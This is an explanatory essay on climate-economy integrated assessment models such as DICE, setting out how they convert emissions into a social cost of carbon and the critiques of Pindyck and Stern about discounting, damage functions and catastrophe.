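# Do climate-economy models leave out catastrophe? The dispute over DICE and its successors

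## How a climate-economy model turns emissions into a cost

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a set of equations that joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Economic activity releases carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet, and the warming harms the economy. An IAM simulates this loop over time and compares the harm with the cost of cutting emissions. The first climate IAMs grew out of the energy models of the 1970s and 1980s. Economists use IAMs to estimate how fast the world should cut emissions and how much each additional ton of carbon dioxide costs the world.

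The best-known climate-economy model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus of Yale University first built around 1990 and has revised ever since. Nordhaus shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2018. Chris Hope's PAGE and Richard Tol's FUND serve the same purpose, and from 2010 the US government based its official carbon values on all three. The models differ considerably in detail. In the versions of about 2010, the US National Academies counted one region and two kinds of damage in DICE, eight regions and four kinds in PAGE, and 16 regions and 14 kinds in FUND.

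Critics say these models leave out climate catastrophe, the outcome that matters most. Judging whether the critics are right requires knowing how a model turns emissions into a cost.

### Two families of model

*Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant 2017) divides these models into two classes. One class, detailed process models, describes the options for cutting emissions and the physical effects of warming, but need not add up those effects in money. Researchers use these models to draw up scenarios of energy use and emissions, and to answer questions such as how to limit warming to 2°C most cheaply. According to *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (Nordhaus 2011), one of the larger models, IGEM, has about 4,000 variables for each year and some 40,000 lines of code, and its developers have never passed it on to another group.

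Cost-benefit models are small by comparison. They combine all the harm from warming into a single figure, so that a modeller can weigh it against the cost of cutting emissions and calculate which policy leaves the world best off. The dispute concerns these models, which include DICE, PAGE and FUND. Critics mainly object to the equation that converts warming into lost output. The objection does not apply to models without such an equation, but those models also cannot be used to put a price on a ton of carbon dioxide.

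### One run of DICE

DICE starts from the standard theory of economic growth, in which a society consumes less now and invests the difference so that it can consume more later. Nordhaus treats the climate as another kind of capital. Greenhouse gases in the air are a negative stock, and money spent on cutting emissions is an investment that reduces it. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out the current version, DICE-2023, which begins in 2020 and runs in five-year steps.

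The first quantity in each step is output, the total of the goods and services that the world produces:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here K is the stock of capital, L is the number of people, and A is productivity, meaning how much the world produces from a given amount of capital and labor. Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share that warming destroys. Population follows United Nations projections, and productivity follows a path that the modellers fix beforehand, which economists call exogenous growth. A damaged economy saves a little less and so builds up less capital, but warming does not slow productivity growth in the model.

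In the working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) calculate industrial emissions from output, starting at about 0.29 tons of carbon dioxide per $1,000. This ratio falls by 1.5% a year at first as technology improves, and land use adds further emissions. The model represents policy as a control rate, μ, the share of emissions that the world avoids, which was about 5% in 2020. The cost of control as a share of output, Λ, was 0.109 × μ^2.6 in that year, so it rises steeply with μ. Avoiding half of all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, and avoiding all of them about 11%. By 2100, cheaper technology lowers the cost of avoiding all emissions to 2.7% of output.

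The emissions add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Land and ocean absorb part of it, but the share they absorb falls as the total grows. In a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons. Earlier versions of DICE did not include this decline in absorption. The 2023 version does, although Barrage and Nordhaus report that it tracks the detailed models poorly for very large pulses.

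Carbon dioxide traps heat, and each doubling of its concentration adds 3.93 watts per square meter. The warming that eventually follows a doubling is called the climate sensitivity. In DICE-2023 it is 3.93 × 0.764, or 3.0°C, which matches the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) gives the IPCC's likely range as 2.5 to 4°C. DICE-2023 splits the warming into two parts. One responds to the extra heat within a few years, and the other, which represents the slow warming of the deep ocean, takes a couple of centuries.

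Temperature then determines Ω, the share of output lost. In the baseline run, which extends the policies of 2023 indefinitely, the world in 2100 is 3.6°C warmer than in 1765 and loses 4.4% of its output to climate damage.

The last quantity is welfare. The world saves some of the output left after damage and abatement, and consumes the rest. DICE converts consumption per person into welfare on a scale where an extra dollar counts for less the richer people are, then multiplies by the number of people. It discounts the result more the further in the future it lies, and adds up all the periods to get a single number, W.

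So far the run is only a projection. To find the best policy, an optimization program searches for the paths of saving and emissions control that make W as large as possible. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (2020) notes that this search assumes perfect foresight, so every decision in the run rests on full knowledge of later abatement costs and damage. Barrage and Nordhaus needed 12 seconds on a fast personal computer to solve 11 scenarios over 500 years. In the published results, the best policy holds warming in 2100 to 2.6°C and damage to 2.3% of output. It leaves the world about $120 trillion better off in present value than the baseline, slightly less than one year's output.

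### The damage function

Everything that warming does to people passes through one equation on its way into W. In DICE-2007, the version that most of the early critics had in front of them, the equation was:

share of output kept = 1 / (1 + 0.0028 × T²)

T is the warming in degrees Celsius. At 3°C, T² is 9 and the denominator is 1.0252, so the world loses about 2.5% of its output. At 6°C, the denominator is 1.1008 and the loss is about 9%. An economy that grows by 2% a year makes up a 9% loss in roughly five years.

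According to *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty* (Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno, 2010), Nordhaus estimated a loss of 1.77% at 2.5°C, assumed that damage grows with the square of temperature, and calculated the coefficient from that single point. The 1.77% includes an allowance for catastrophe, equal to its estimated cost multiplied by its estimated probability. DICE treats this allowance as a smooth, certain, annual loss, and no run of the model includes a catastrophe actually happening.

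DICE-2023 has a simpler form and a larger coefficient:

share of output kept = 1 − 0.003467 × T²

The coefficient is in the working paper, and it reproduces the losses of 3.1% at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C that Barrage and Nordhaus give in the published paper. The coefficient is almost twice the DICE-2016 figure, partly because they added an allowance for tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system changes in a self-reinforcing and often irreversible way.

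| Warming | Output lost, DICE-2007 | Output lost, DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 4.5°C | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| 6°C | 9.2% | 12.5% |

The last two rows need a warning from Nordhaus himself. He wrote in 2011 that he had calibrated the function for warming of 1 to 4°C and that evidence beyond that was very limited. He added that the older formula was of limited use for catastrophic climate change because it can never take away more than 100% of output. Barrage and Nordhaus likewise call the new function "not well-suited" to warming above 4°C, and note that a quadratic curve does not reflect concerns about thresholds. Their baseline stays under 4°C until 2100 but may exceed it afterwards. In the working paper's baseline, which was slightly hotter than the published one, warming reached 5.4°C by 2150. The calculations still include those later years, at a discount.

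### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present money value of all the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, a modeller runs the model as it stands, then adds one ton to the emissions of a single year, say 2020, and runs it again. In the second run, the atmosphere holds slightly more carbon dioxide, each later year is slightly warmer, and the damage function removes slightly more output. The modeller subtracts consumption in the second run from consumption in the first to find each year's loss, converts each loss to its value in 2020, and adds them up.

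In DICE the optimization program delivers the same answer without a second run. Barrage and Nordhaus define the SCC as the effect on welfare of a ton emitted in year t, divided by the effect on welfare of a dollar consumed in that year. With a minus sign to make the harm a positive cost, this is:

SCC(t) = − (∂W/∂E(t)) / (∂W/∂C(t))

The division turns units of welfare into dollars. For 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the SCC at $66 a ton in the baseline, in 2019 dollars, and $50 if the world follows the best policy. A ton does less harm under the best policy because the world is cooler. When damage grows as the square of temperature, warming from 3°C to 3.1°C reduces output by about three times as large a share as warming from 1°C to 1.1°C. The SCC also rises over time, to $175 by 2050 in the baseline, because the world gets hotter and there is more output to lose.

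### The discount rate

A ton emitted today does much of its harm to people who are not yet born, so a great deal depends on the step in which the modeller converts later losses to present ones. The discount rate is the yearly rate of that conversion. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, gives the simplest formula for it:

R = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which measures how much less a unit of welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, simply because it comes later. The second term accounts for future people being richer. Consumption per person grows at the rate g, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. A dollar counts half as much to someone with twice the consumption if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

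Nordhaus chose the values in DICE-2007 to match what investors earn in markets, reasoning that money spent on the climate could have gone into other investments. With δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth of 2% a year, R is 5.5%. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate economics, argued on ethical grounds that people's welfare should not count for less because they were born later. He set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive, and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3%, R is 1.4%.

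Compounding over a century turns the gap between the two rates into a large difference in present value. At 5.5%, $100 of damage a hundred years from now is worth $100 / 1.055^100, or about 47 cents today. At 1.4%, it is worth about $25, more than fifty times as much. Pure time preference, the part of the dispute that gets the most attention, accounts for only part of the difference. Replacing only Nordhaus's δ with Stern's lowers R from 5.5% to 4.1%, while replacing only η lowers it to 3.5%.

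Nordhaus's book on DICE-2007 put the SCC at around $20 or less, by Pindyck's account, and the Stern Review implied more than $200. Discounting was not the only difference between them, since Stern used a version of PAGE with other assumptions about damage and abatement as well. DICE-2023 allows a cleaner comparison, because Barrage and Nordhaus solved the same model at five constant discount rates:

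| Discount rate | Value today of $100 in a century | SCC for 2020 (2019 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.76 | $32 |
| 4% | $1.98 | $49 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $87 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $176 |
| 1% | $36.97 | $485 |

Barrage and Nordhaus prefer a discount rate that starts at 4.5% and declines over time, which gives an SCC of $50 under the best policy. Tripling the damage coefficient, so that 3°C of warming causes a 9% loss, raises the SCC to $124. Cutting the discount rate from 4% to 2% has a larger effect. They also find that several recent models give similar SCC estimates at the same discount rate. This agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but less about catastrophe, since the models could all omit the same things.

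### Three positions

Economists hold three main positions on these models. Pindyck, an economist at MIT, considers them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argues that the modeller picks the discount rate, nobody knows the climate sensitivity well enough, the damage function has no basis in theory or data, and the results provide no information about catastrophe, which ought to drive the SCC. Stern accepts that economics can guide climate policy but argues that these models are bound to produce small damage estimates, because they assume growth continues regardless of warming and their damage functions leave out the largest risks. Nordhaus, Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defend the models as imperfect but useful. Weyant attributes much of the uncertainty to incomplete scientific understanding of the climate and the economy, which a different way of building models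 would not remove. The three sides disagree about whether any evidence supports the damage function beyond 3 or 4°C, whether warming can slow growth itself, and whether a model can represent catastrophe or only assume a number for it. They also disagree about whether a government that must put some price on carbon does better with a doubtful calculation than with expert judgment or a price set to meet a climate target.

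## Pindyck's case: the models tell policymakers very little

Pindyck accepts that burning carbon harms people who had no part in the decision to burn it. He argues that an IAM cannot measure this harm, not that the harm is small. Because of his objections to the discount rate, the climate sensitivity, the damage function and the treatment of catastrophe, he concluded in 2013 that publishing an SCC of $21 a ton, as the US government did in 2010, gives the public a false idea of how much anyone knows.

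Some of these objections have held up better than others.

### Inputs the modeller is free to choose

Pindyck begins with the discount rate, R = δ + ηg. Estimates of δ, the rate of pure time preference, from financial data range from 2 to 5% a year, while some economists argue on ethical grounds that it should be zero. He doubts that economics can settle the matter. Suppose John saves a tenth of his income for the education of grandchildren who are not yet born, and Jane, who earns the same, spends everything on sports cars, boats and wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but they would be relying on their own values, not on economics. Pindyck concludes that policymakers must choose δ, and that they could defend even a negative value if they cared more about their great-grandchildren than about themselves. The other parameter, η, is hardly more certain. Research on financial markets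 suggests 1.5 to 4 or more, and a policymaker thinking about inequality between generations might pick anything from 1 to 3.

With growth of 2% a year, the ends of these ranges give discount rates of 2% and 13%. Nobody runs a climate model at 13%, but much smaller differences in the rate are enough to change the answer. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calls the model "almost a distraction" because choosing a discount rate more or less determines the SCC. The DICE-2023 results partly support him, since the SCC rises about fifteenfold as the rate falls from 5% to 1%. The US government's working group avoided the problem by choosing 3%, a middling rate that its members could accept.

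It is less clear that this counts against IAMs in particular, because any method that puts a present value on losses a century away needs a discount rate, including Pindyck's own.

### Feedback and the climate sensitivity

Warming sets off further changes that add to it or offset it. Warmer air holds more water vapor, for example, which traps more heat. Pindyck takes a simple formula for the combined effect from the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker:

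λ = λ₀ / (1 − f)

Here λ is the climate sensitivity, λ₀ is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause without any feedback, and f is the total strength of the feedbacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If λ₀ is 1.2°C, a common estimate, the formula gives these values:

| Feedback, f | Climate sensitivity, λ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C |
| 0.9 | 12.0°C |

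Raising f by 0.1 adds 0.6°C of warming if f starts at 0.5, and 6°C if it starts at 0.8. A small error in estimating feedback can therefore cause a large error in estimating warming, especially when f is close to 1.

Studies that the IPCC reviewed in 2007 implied, on average, a chance of about 5% that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C. Pindyck thought even this estimate assumed too much knowledge. Roe and Baker had assumed that the uncertainty about f follows a bell curve, but nobody knew whether that was right, and the government's working group had based its own estimates on their formula. Pindyck cited two other climate scientists, Myles Allen and David Frame, who considered climate sensitivity "unknowable".

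This premise has since weakened. Pindyck (2023) reports in a set of lecture slides, *What We Know and Don't Know About Climate Change*, that the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4.0°C in 2021. With λ₀ at 1.2°C, the new range corresponds to values of f between 0.52 and 0.70, where the magnification is moderate. The slides still illustrate the problem with an f of 0.95, give or take 0.03, which makes the sensitivity 12.5 to 50 times λ₀. A doubling of carbon dioxide would then cause at least 15°C of warming, far more than any estimate in use. A small chance of very high sensitivity remains, but calling the sensitivity "unknowable" now looks too strong.

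### An equation with nothing behind it

Pindyck has always considered the damage function a weaker part of the models than the climate sensitivity. Economists can at least use physics to argue about which probabilities for climate sensitivity fit the evidence, but they have no similar starting point for damage. No economic theory implies that losses rise with the square of temperature. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, suggested another formula, in which the share of output kept is exp(−βT²), because it allows greater losses at high temperatures. Pindyck considers that formula equally arbitrary. He also points out that Tol's description of FUND introduces several equations with the words "The assumed model is".

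Pindyck thinks the numbers in the equation are no better founded. Modellers usually pick parameters that give a loss of 1 or 2% of output at 2°C and 2 to 4% at 3 or 4°C, which agrees with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing the IPCC, which had written in 2007 that 4°C of warming could reduce world output by 1 to 5%. The IPCC had taken that range from its own survey of IAMs.

Pindyck acknowledges that economists know something about the effects of warming, and cites a growing body of statistical work on harvests, deaths and economic growth. But these studies draw on short periods and small changes in the weather, so they can't show what happens in the 20 or 50 years after the average temperature rises by 5°C. Adaptation makes the effects harder to predict. American farmers who moved west in the 19th century learned to grow wheat in much harsher climates, but nobody knows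 how far people will be able to adapt in the next century. *The Climate Policy Dilemma* (Pindyck 2012) suggests that the economic impact of warming may be even less knowable than the climate sensitivity.

Pindyck thinks the damage could be larger than DICE implies, or smaller if people adapt successfully. He accepts that using the equations may do little harm at 2 or 3°C, where economists roughly agree that losses will be small, though he adds that this consensus might be completely wrong. He calls entering 5 or 7°C "a completely meaningless exercise". Nordhaus also warns against relying on his function at such temperatures, so they disagree less on this point than the tone of the dispute suggests. They disagree about whether a model with this gap can still guide policy.

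### Why catastrophe matters most

Climate scientists who speak of catastrophe usually mean extreme warming, such as 7 or 8°C by 2100. Pindyck means a very large fall in human welfare, which could result from a moderate rise in temperature and might not result from extreme warming if people somehow adapted.

He believes such outcomes drive the SCC because the most likely ones, once discounted at any rate well above 1%, add up to very little. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, imagines an expert asked about losses in 50 years. The expert sees a 25% chance of no loss, a 50% chance of losing 2% of GDP, smaller chances of losing 5% or 10%, a 5% chance of losing 20%, and a 4% chance of losing half. The two worst outcomes have a combined probability of only 9% but make up nearly 60% of the expected loss. In one version of the calculation, ruling them out lowers the SCC from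 $124 to $55.

Pindyck invented these probabilities, so the example shows only that a small chance of disaster can dominate the total. Whether it does depends on the true probabilities, which he says nobody knows. The premise also depends on the discount rate, since at 1% DICE-2023 produces a very high SCC from ordinary damage alone.

Pindyck's charge that the models ignore catastrophe is slightly too strong, because the DICE damage function includes an allowance for it. But running the model cannot show whether that allowance was a good guess.

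### Random draws from arbitrary distributions

Many modellers reply that they can handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value, run the model thousands of times with values drawn at random, and average the results.

Pindyck answers that nobody knows the right distributions either and, worse, that nobody knows the right equation. Suppose a modeller carefully chooses distributions for the parameters of the DICE damage function and later suspects that damage rises with the cube of temperature. At 6°C, the DICE-2007 formula gives a loss of 9%, while a cubic formula that matches it at 3°C gives 17%. No number of random draws from the first equation would have shown the modeller that the second might be right. Pindyck argues that if people do not understand how one thing affects another, simulating an arbitrary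 model of the relationship a thousand times will not help them understand it.

Pindyck had tested part of this claim in 2012. He took three probability distributions for warming by 2100 and gave them all a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 2.1°C, but their tails differed. The gamma distribution has a thin tail, so the probability of extreme warming falls quickly. The Frechet distribution has a fatter tail, and the distribution that Roe and Baker derived from their feedback formula has a very fat one. Pindyck thought all three were credible because there is so little evidence on warming above 6 or 8°C.

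For each distribution he calculated society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption it should give up, now and in every later year, to keep warming in 2100 at or below 3°C. The thin-tailed gamma distribution gave the highest figure, and the very fat-tailed Roe-Baker distribution gave a very low one. This is because the fat-tailed distributions put most of their probability between 1 and 4°C, and less than the gamma distribution does between 5 and 8°C. Their extra probability of extreme warming was too small to make up the difference.

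The test supports Pindyck's point that a choice nobody can justify may change the answer a great deal. It is weaker evidence about fat tails, because it relies on the kind of mild damage assumption he criticizes elsewhere. He assumed that 4°C of warming would lower output in 2100 by 3%. By the same relationship, 10°C would lower it by only about 7%, so even a run with extreme warming contained no catastrophe. If damage rose steeply at high temperatures, the fat-tailed distributions could produce the highest willingness to pay. When he doubled the damage, willingness to pay roughly doubled, reaching nearly 10% under the gamma distribution for the parameter values most favorable to action (δ at zero and η close to 1). It fell sharply once δ rose to 1 or 2%.

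### The look of science

Pindyck's harshest passages concern honesty. He compares IAMs with the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth*, an early-1970s report that predicted the world would soon run short of oil, copper and other resources and that its economies would then contract. The argument left out prices. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Pindyck notes that the models did little more than attach growth rates to this argument, as Nordhaus himself had shown at the time. But because solving them took a computer, journalists and politicians gave the argument more authority than it deserved.

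Pindyck accepts that developers of IAMs try to base their equations on climate science and economics, but he thinks those fields offer too little guidance on what the equations should be. He accuses modellers of overselling their results and keeping quiet about the weak points, so that officials mistake one economist's opinion for a scientific finding. The charge of silence seems unfair to Nordhaus, who has published warnings, but it has more force as a criticism of how governments present the final number.

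Pindyck does see a use for the models as teaching devices. The early versions of DICE helped economists understand how the climate and the economy affect each other, and he praises Nordhaus's 2013 book *The Climate Casino* for using DICE to teach. He argues that a model can help make an account coherent even if it can't supply the numbers. The 2017 journal version of his article ends more gently than the working paper. In the conclusion, which Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* reprints, he writes that the limits of IAMs do not make them useless. He also recommends varying a few key parameters one at a time, which he considers more informative than a Monte Carlo simulation and easier to follow.

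### Dividing the benefit by the tons

Pindyck proposes asking experts directly about catastrophe instead of using an IAM. He compares the task with judging the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts had no data and no reliable model, so they worked from events that could plausibly happen. Their estimates still helped governments judge the value of arms control.

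For the climate, the experts would first list some plausible catastrophes under current policies, each expressed as a percentage loss of GDP, and attach probabilities to them. By plausible, Pindyck means acceptable to a range of economists and climate scientists. They need not agree on causes. A 30% loss counts the same whether it comes from extreme warming with moderate effects or from moderate warming with extreme ones. An economist then calculates B, the present value of avoiding these losses. Next, the experts estimate ΔE, the total reduction in emissions that would prevent the catastrophes. The carbon value is the ratio of the two:

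SCC = B / ΔE

This is an average over a very large cut in emissions, whereas an IAM calculates the harm from one additional ton. Pindyck sees using an average as an advantage, because no expert could say what a single ton will do and governments need a figure they can keep using for many years.

Pindyck suggests as an example that, 50 years from now, climate change might reduce GDP by 10%, 30% or 50%, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The remaining probability of 0.65 is for no catastrophe. The expected loss is:

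0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5%

He leaves the example there. Some purely illustrative figures can complete it. Let world output be $100 trillion today and grow by 2% a year, let the loss begin in year 50 and last for ever, and suppose that preventing it means avoiding 1,500 billion tons of carbon dioxide. Output in year 50 would be about $270 trillion, so the expected loss in that year is about $20 trillion. In trillions of dollars, the present value of all the losses is:

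B = 0.075 × 100 × e^(−50 × (R − 0.02)) / (R − 0.02)

| Discount rate, R | B | B / ΔE |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $455 trillion | about $300 a ton |
| 4% | $138 trillion | about $90 a ton |
| 5% | $56 trillion | about $40 a ton |

At 2% the sum has no limit, because the losses grow as fast as discounting shrinks them. Doubling all the probabilities would double the carbon value, while lowering the discount rate from 5% to 3% multiplies it by eight. The same cut in the discount rate raises the SCC less than threefold in DICE-2023. The discount rate still dominates the result, and it matters even more in this example than in the model Pindyck wants to replace, because all the losses come after year 50.

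Pindyck later changed the method in a way that makes the SCC less sensitive to the discount rate. He now discounts the avoided tons as well as the avoided losses. He assumes that cutting a ton will always cost the same in real terms, so a cut far in the future has a lower present cost. In his own example, raising the discount rate from 2.5% to 6% then lowers the SCC only from $121 to $65. Much of this stability comes from his further assumption that, without new policies, emissions and output both grow by 2% a year indefinitely, so the two growth rates cancel in the formula. In the illustration above, if the world avoided 30 billion tons a year for 50 years, discounting the tons would give an SCC of about $590 at 3% and $100 at 5%, still a wide gap.

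A more basic difficulty is that experts cannot estimate ΔE without some idea of how emissions affect temperature and how temperature affects the economy, the two links that Pindyck finds missing from the models and says cannot be known. He expects the objection that experts use mental models and would do better to write them down. He answers that an IAM's equations are already expert opinion, with the modeller as the only expert, and that a short list of probabilities from many people is easier to inspect. His method does make it clearer where the numbers come from, but it does not make them better informed.

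### What the experts answered

Pindyck carried out his proposal in 2016. He searched ten years of publications on climate change, kept the most cited tenth in each of five fields, and sent a questionnaire to 6,833 of their authors. About 1,000 replied. Many replies were incomplete or made no sense, which left about 600 usable ones, or about 9% of the number he had sent. He then dropped the most extreme replies, leaving 534.

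In the questionnaire, Pindyck asked how fast emissions would grow over the next 50 years if governments took no further steps. He also asked for the most likely loss of world GDP in 2066 and in 2150, and for the probability that the loss in 2066 would reach at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Respondents gave a discount rate and the growth rate of emissions that would bring the chance of a 20% loss close to zero, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Pindyck fitted a probability curve to the answers and calculated the benefit of eliminating the chance of a loss above 20%.

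The experts largely agreed about emissions. On average, they expected emissions to grow 2.3% a year without new policies and thought emissions would have to fall 1.8% a year to avoid catastrophe. The questionnaire may partly explain this agreement, because its background notes suggested growth of about 2% without new policies. The average discount rate was 2.9%, close to the government's 3%, although individual answers varied widely.

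The respondents were pessimistic about damage but disagreed widely about its size. The curves that Pindyck fitted to all the answers imply a 26% chance that climate change will reduce world GDP by a fifth or more by 2066. Among respondents whose answers were complete enough for an individual calculation, the most likely loss in that year averaged about 11%. The loss in the DICE-2023 baseline is only 4.4% even in 2100.

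Pindyck calculated an SCC for each of 386 people. The mean was $291 a ton overall, $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists. About a third of the values were below $100, many were between $100 and $700, and a few exceeded $1,000. Because he used the same 3% discount rate for everyone, the spread came mainly from disagreement about the probabilities of large losses.

He also pooled the answers and calculated one SCC for each group, with the discount rate that its members gave on average. These estimates depend heavily on whose answers count:

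| Respondents | Number | SCC per ton |
|---|---|---|
| All | 534 | $209–295 |
| Those fairly or very confident about their probabilities | 230 | $108–138 |
| All, with more of the extreme answers removed | 409 | $147–243 |
| Confident respondents, with more of the extreme answers removed | 212 | $67–86 |

The ranges reflect different choices of probability curve. Thin-tailed and fat-tailed curves fitted the answers about equally well, so the survey could not settle which kind is right. Pindyck declined to name a single figure. He wrote that the right number is around $80 if a reader gives more weight to economists and confident respondents and removes outliers, and closer to $200 if the reader treats all the experts equally. Both are well above the roughly $40 the US government was using at the time.

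Pindyck acknowledges weaknesses in the survey. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and some may have exaggerated to influence policy. Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so careless guesses about rare events tend to push the average up. Some scientists may not have known what GDP includes. Other errors could have lowered the result, such as forgetting to count deaths and damaged ecosystems. He could not interview respondents to clear up such confusion, and he thinks a proper study should do so.

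The survey is reasonable evidence that many researchers who publish on climate change expect much worse damage than DICE projects. But it has not narrowed the range of SCC estimates, which is at least as wide as the range Pindyck criticized the models for. He considers the spread a fair measure of ignorance and another reason to distrust a model that produces one number. Howard and Sylvan (2016) responded to his original proposal with a compromise that keeps the IAMs but uses expert opinion to set their parameters.

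### A carbon tax as insurance

Pindyck describes cutting emissions as insurance, in which society pays to make an unlikely catastrophe less likely, and he does not conclude that governments should wait. In 2013 he pointed to a case for starting with a carbon tax at the government's own figure, $21 a ton or the updated $33, and adjusting it as knowledge improves. Although he dismissed the calculation behind that figure, he valued it as a politically acceptable start that would establish that emitting carbon has a cost and that emitters should pay it.

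Pindyck left open in 2012 the harder question of how much insurance to buy. He defined a stringent policy as one that costs more than 2 or 3% of GDP a year and argued that only the possibility of catastrophe could justify it. He also warned against considering the climate alone. If society would pay 10% of GDP to prevent a climate catastrophe, it might pay as much to prevent nuclear terrorism, a pandemic or any of several other disasters. It would not give up 60 or 70% of its income to prevent them all, so it should pay less for each one than it would if that were the only threat.

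By 2023 Pindyck was more definite, saying that uncertainty is a reason to act early and that a carbon tax is the most efficient way to reduce emissions. Where a tax is politically impossible, he suggested subsidies, mandates and more nuclear power instead. He expected warming to exceed 2°C anyway, because he doubted that China, India and other large emitters would cut emissions fast enough. He therefore wanted governments to invest immediately in sea walls, heat-resistant crops and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away.

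## Stern's case: the models assume that damage will be modest

Pindyck believes that the true damage could be larger or smaller than the models imply, whereas Stern believes that the models understate it. In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) describes how this understatement builds up in stages. Climate scientists leave out processes they cannot yet model, researchers who study the impacts concentrate on those they can measure, and economists add assumptions that come close to guaranteeing a small loss. Stern does not claim to know what a world 4°C warmer would be like, but he argues that some of the plausible outcomes are disastrous and far from improbable, so a model that almost excludes them is a poor basis for advice.

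### What is missing before the economics begins

The climate models of 2013 generally left out methane from thawing permafrost and the sea bed, the collapse of ice sheets on land, and many interactions between warming and ecosystems. They included the collapse of tropical forests and ocean currents, but may have understated the risk. They also had trouble reproducing some abrupt past changes, such as the rapid transformation of the Sahara, which was green several thousand years ago. Stern quotes the climate scientist Brian Hoskins, who described the models' output as "the climate we get if we are very lucky". Stern objects when people then drop the missing risks from the argument, but he does not blame the modellers, since every model has to leave things out.

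Stern expects warming to do most of its harm through water, in droughts, floods, storms and rising seas. Researchers often study something easier. Some compare a cool city with a warm one, such as Helsinki with Madrid, which misses the extreme weather that a change in the global climate would bring. Others fit a curve to small temperature changes and extend it to large ones, so the answer depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Others count mainly crops. Agriculture makes up about 15% of India's output, so a 20% fall in yields would lower GDP by only 3%. But warming that reduced yields that much might also disrupt the monsoon, alter the rivers that flow from the Himalayas and force people to move. Stern thinks that mass migration could cause long wars, which no peace treaty could settle because the climate would not change back.

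Thomas Stoerk, Gernot Wagner and Bob Ward later made a similar complaint. According to a 2018 press release, *Economic models significantly underestimate climate change risks*, they found that researchers often do not put a monetary value on physical impacts, and that climate economists have largely ignored those impacts.

All this makes a confident forecast of small damage hard to justify. It is weaker evidence that damage will be large, because Stern cannot estimate the size of the missing risks. One of his premises is also dated. In 2013 he put the chance of eventually reaching 4°C at 20 to 60% on the emissions paths of the time. By 2021, when Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor revised their critique of IAMs in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, governments had promised larger cuts. The three expected warming of slightly more than 2°C by about 2100 if governments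 kept those promises in full, with a serious risk of more than 3°C.

### Growth that warming cannot slow

Stern's main target is the economics. He finds four features that have changed little since the first IAMs: growth comes from outside the model, damage reduces only the current year's output, the damage is small, and the range of risks is narrow. The first two are visible in the equation for output, which in simplified form is:

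output = f(t) × (1 − D(T)) × F(K, N, L)

F is what the economy can produce from its capital (K), labor (N) and land (L) with a given technology. The factor f(t) raises this output to reflect technical progress up to year t, and modellers often let it grow at a steady rate. D(T) is the share of output that the world loses when it is T degrees warmer. DICE has the same structure.

Temperature appears only in D. If storms and heat reduce output in 2080, the economy still starts 2081 with its land and technology intact. Its capital may be smaller because people saved less in the bad year, but Stern notes that this effect is generally small. f(t) keeps growing whatever happens to the climate.

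Stern shows the consequence with a simple table. Output today is 100, and the entries give output after a century:

| Growth per year | No damage | 5% loss | 10% loss | 20% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 256 | 243 | 216 | 135 |
| 2% | 724 | 688 | 652 | 579 | 362 |
| 3% | 1,922 | 1,826 | 1,730 | 1,538 | 961 |

After a century of 2% growth, a world that loses half its output to climate change still produces more than three and a half times as much as today. Damage would have to reach 86% of output before output fell back to its present level. So a modeller who assumes this growth rate has more or less decided, before considering the climate, that future generations will be rich.

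The result changes if warming affects growth itself. If it lowers the growth rate from 2% to 1.5%, output after a century is 443 instead of 724, a loss of 39%, and the gap keeps widening. At 1% growth, the loss is 63%. Whether warming slows growth is an empirical question, but the equation assumes that it doesn't. Stern does not find steady growth credible at temperatures that could destroy infrastructure and drive hundreds of millions of people from their homes. His objection is weaker at 2°C, where few economists expect disruption on that scale.

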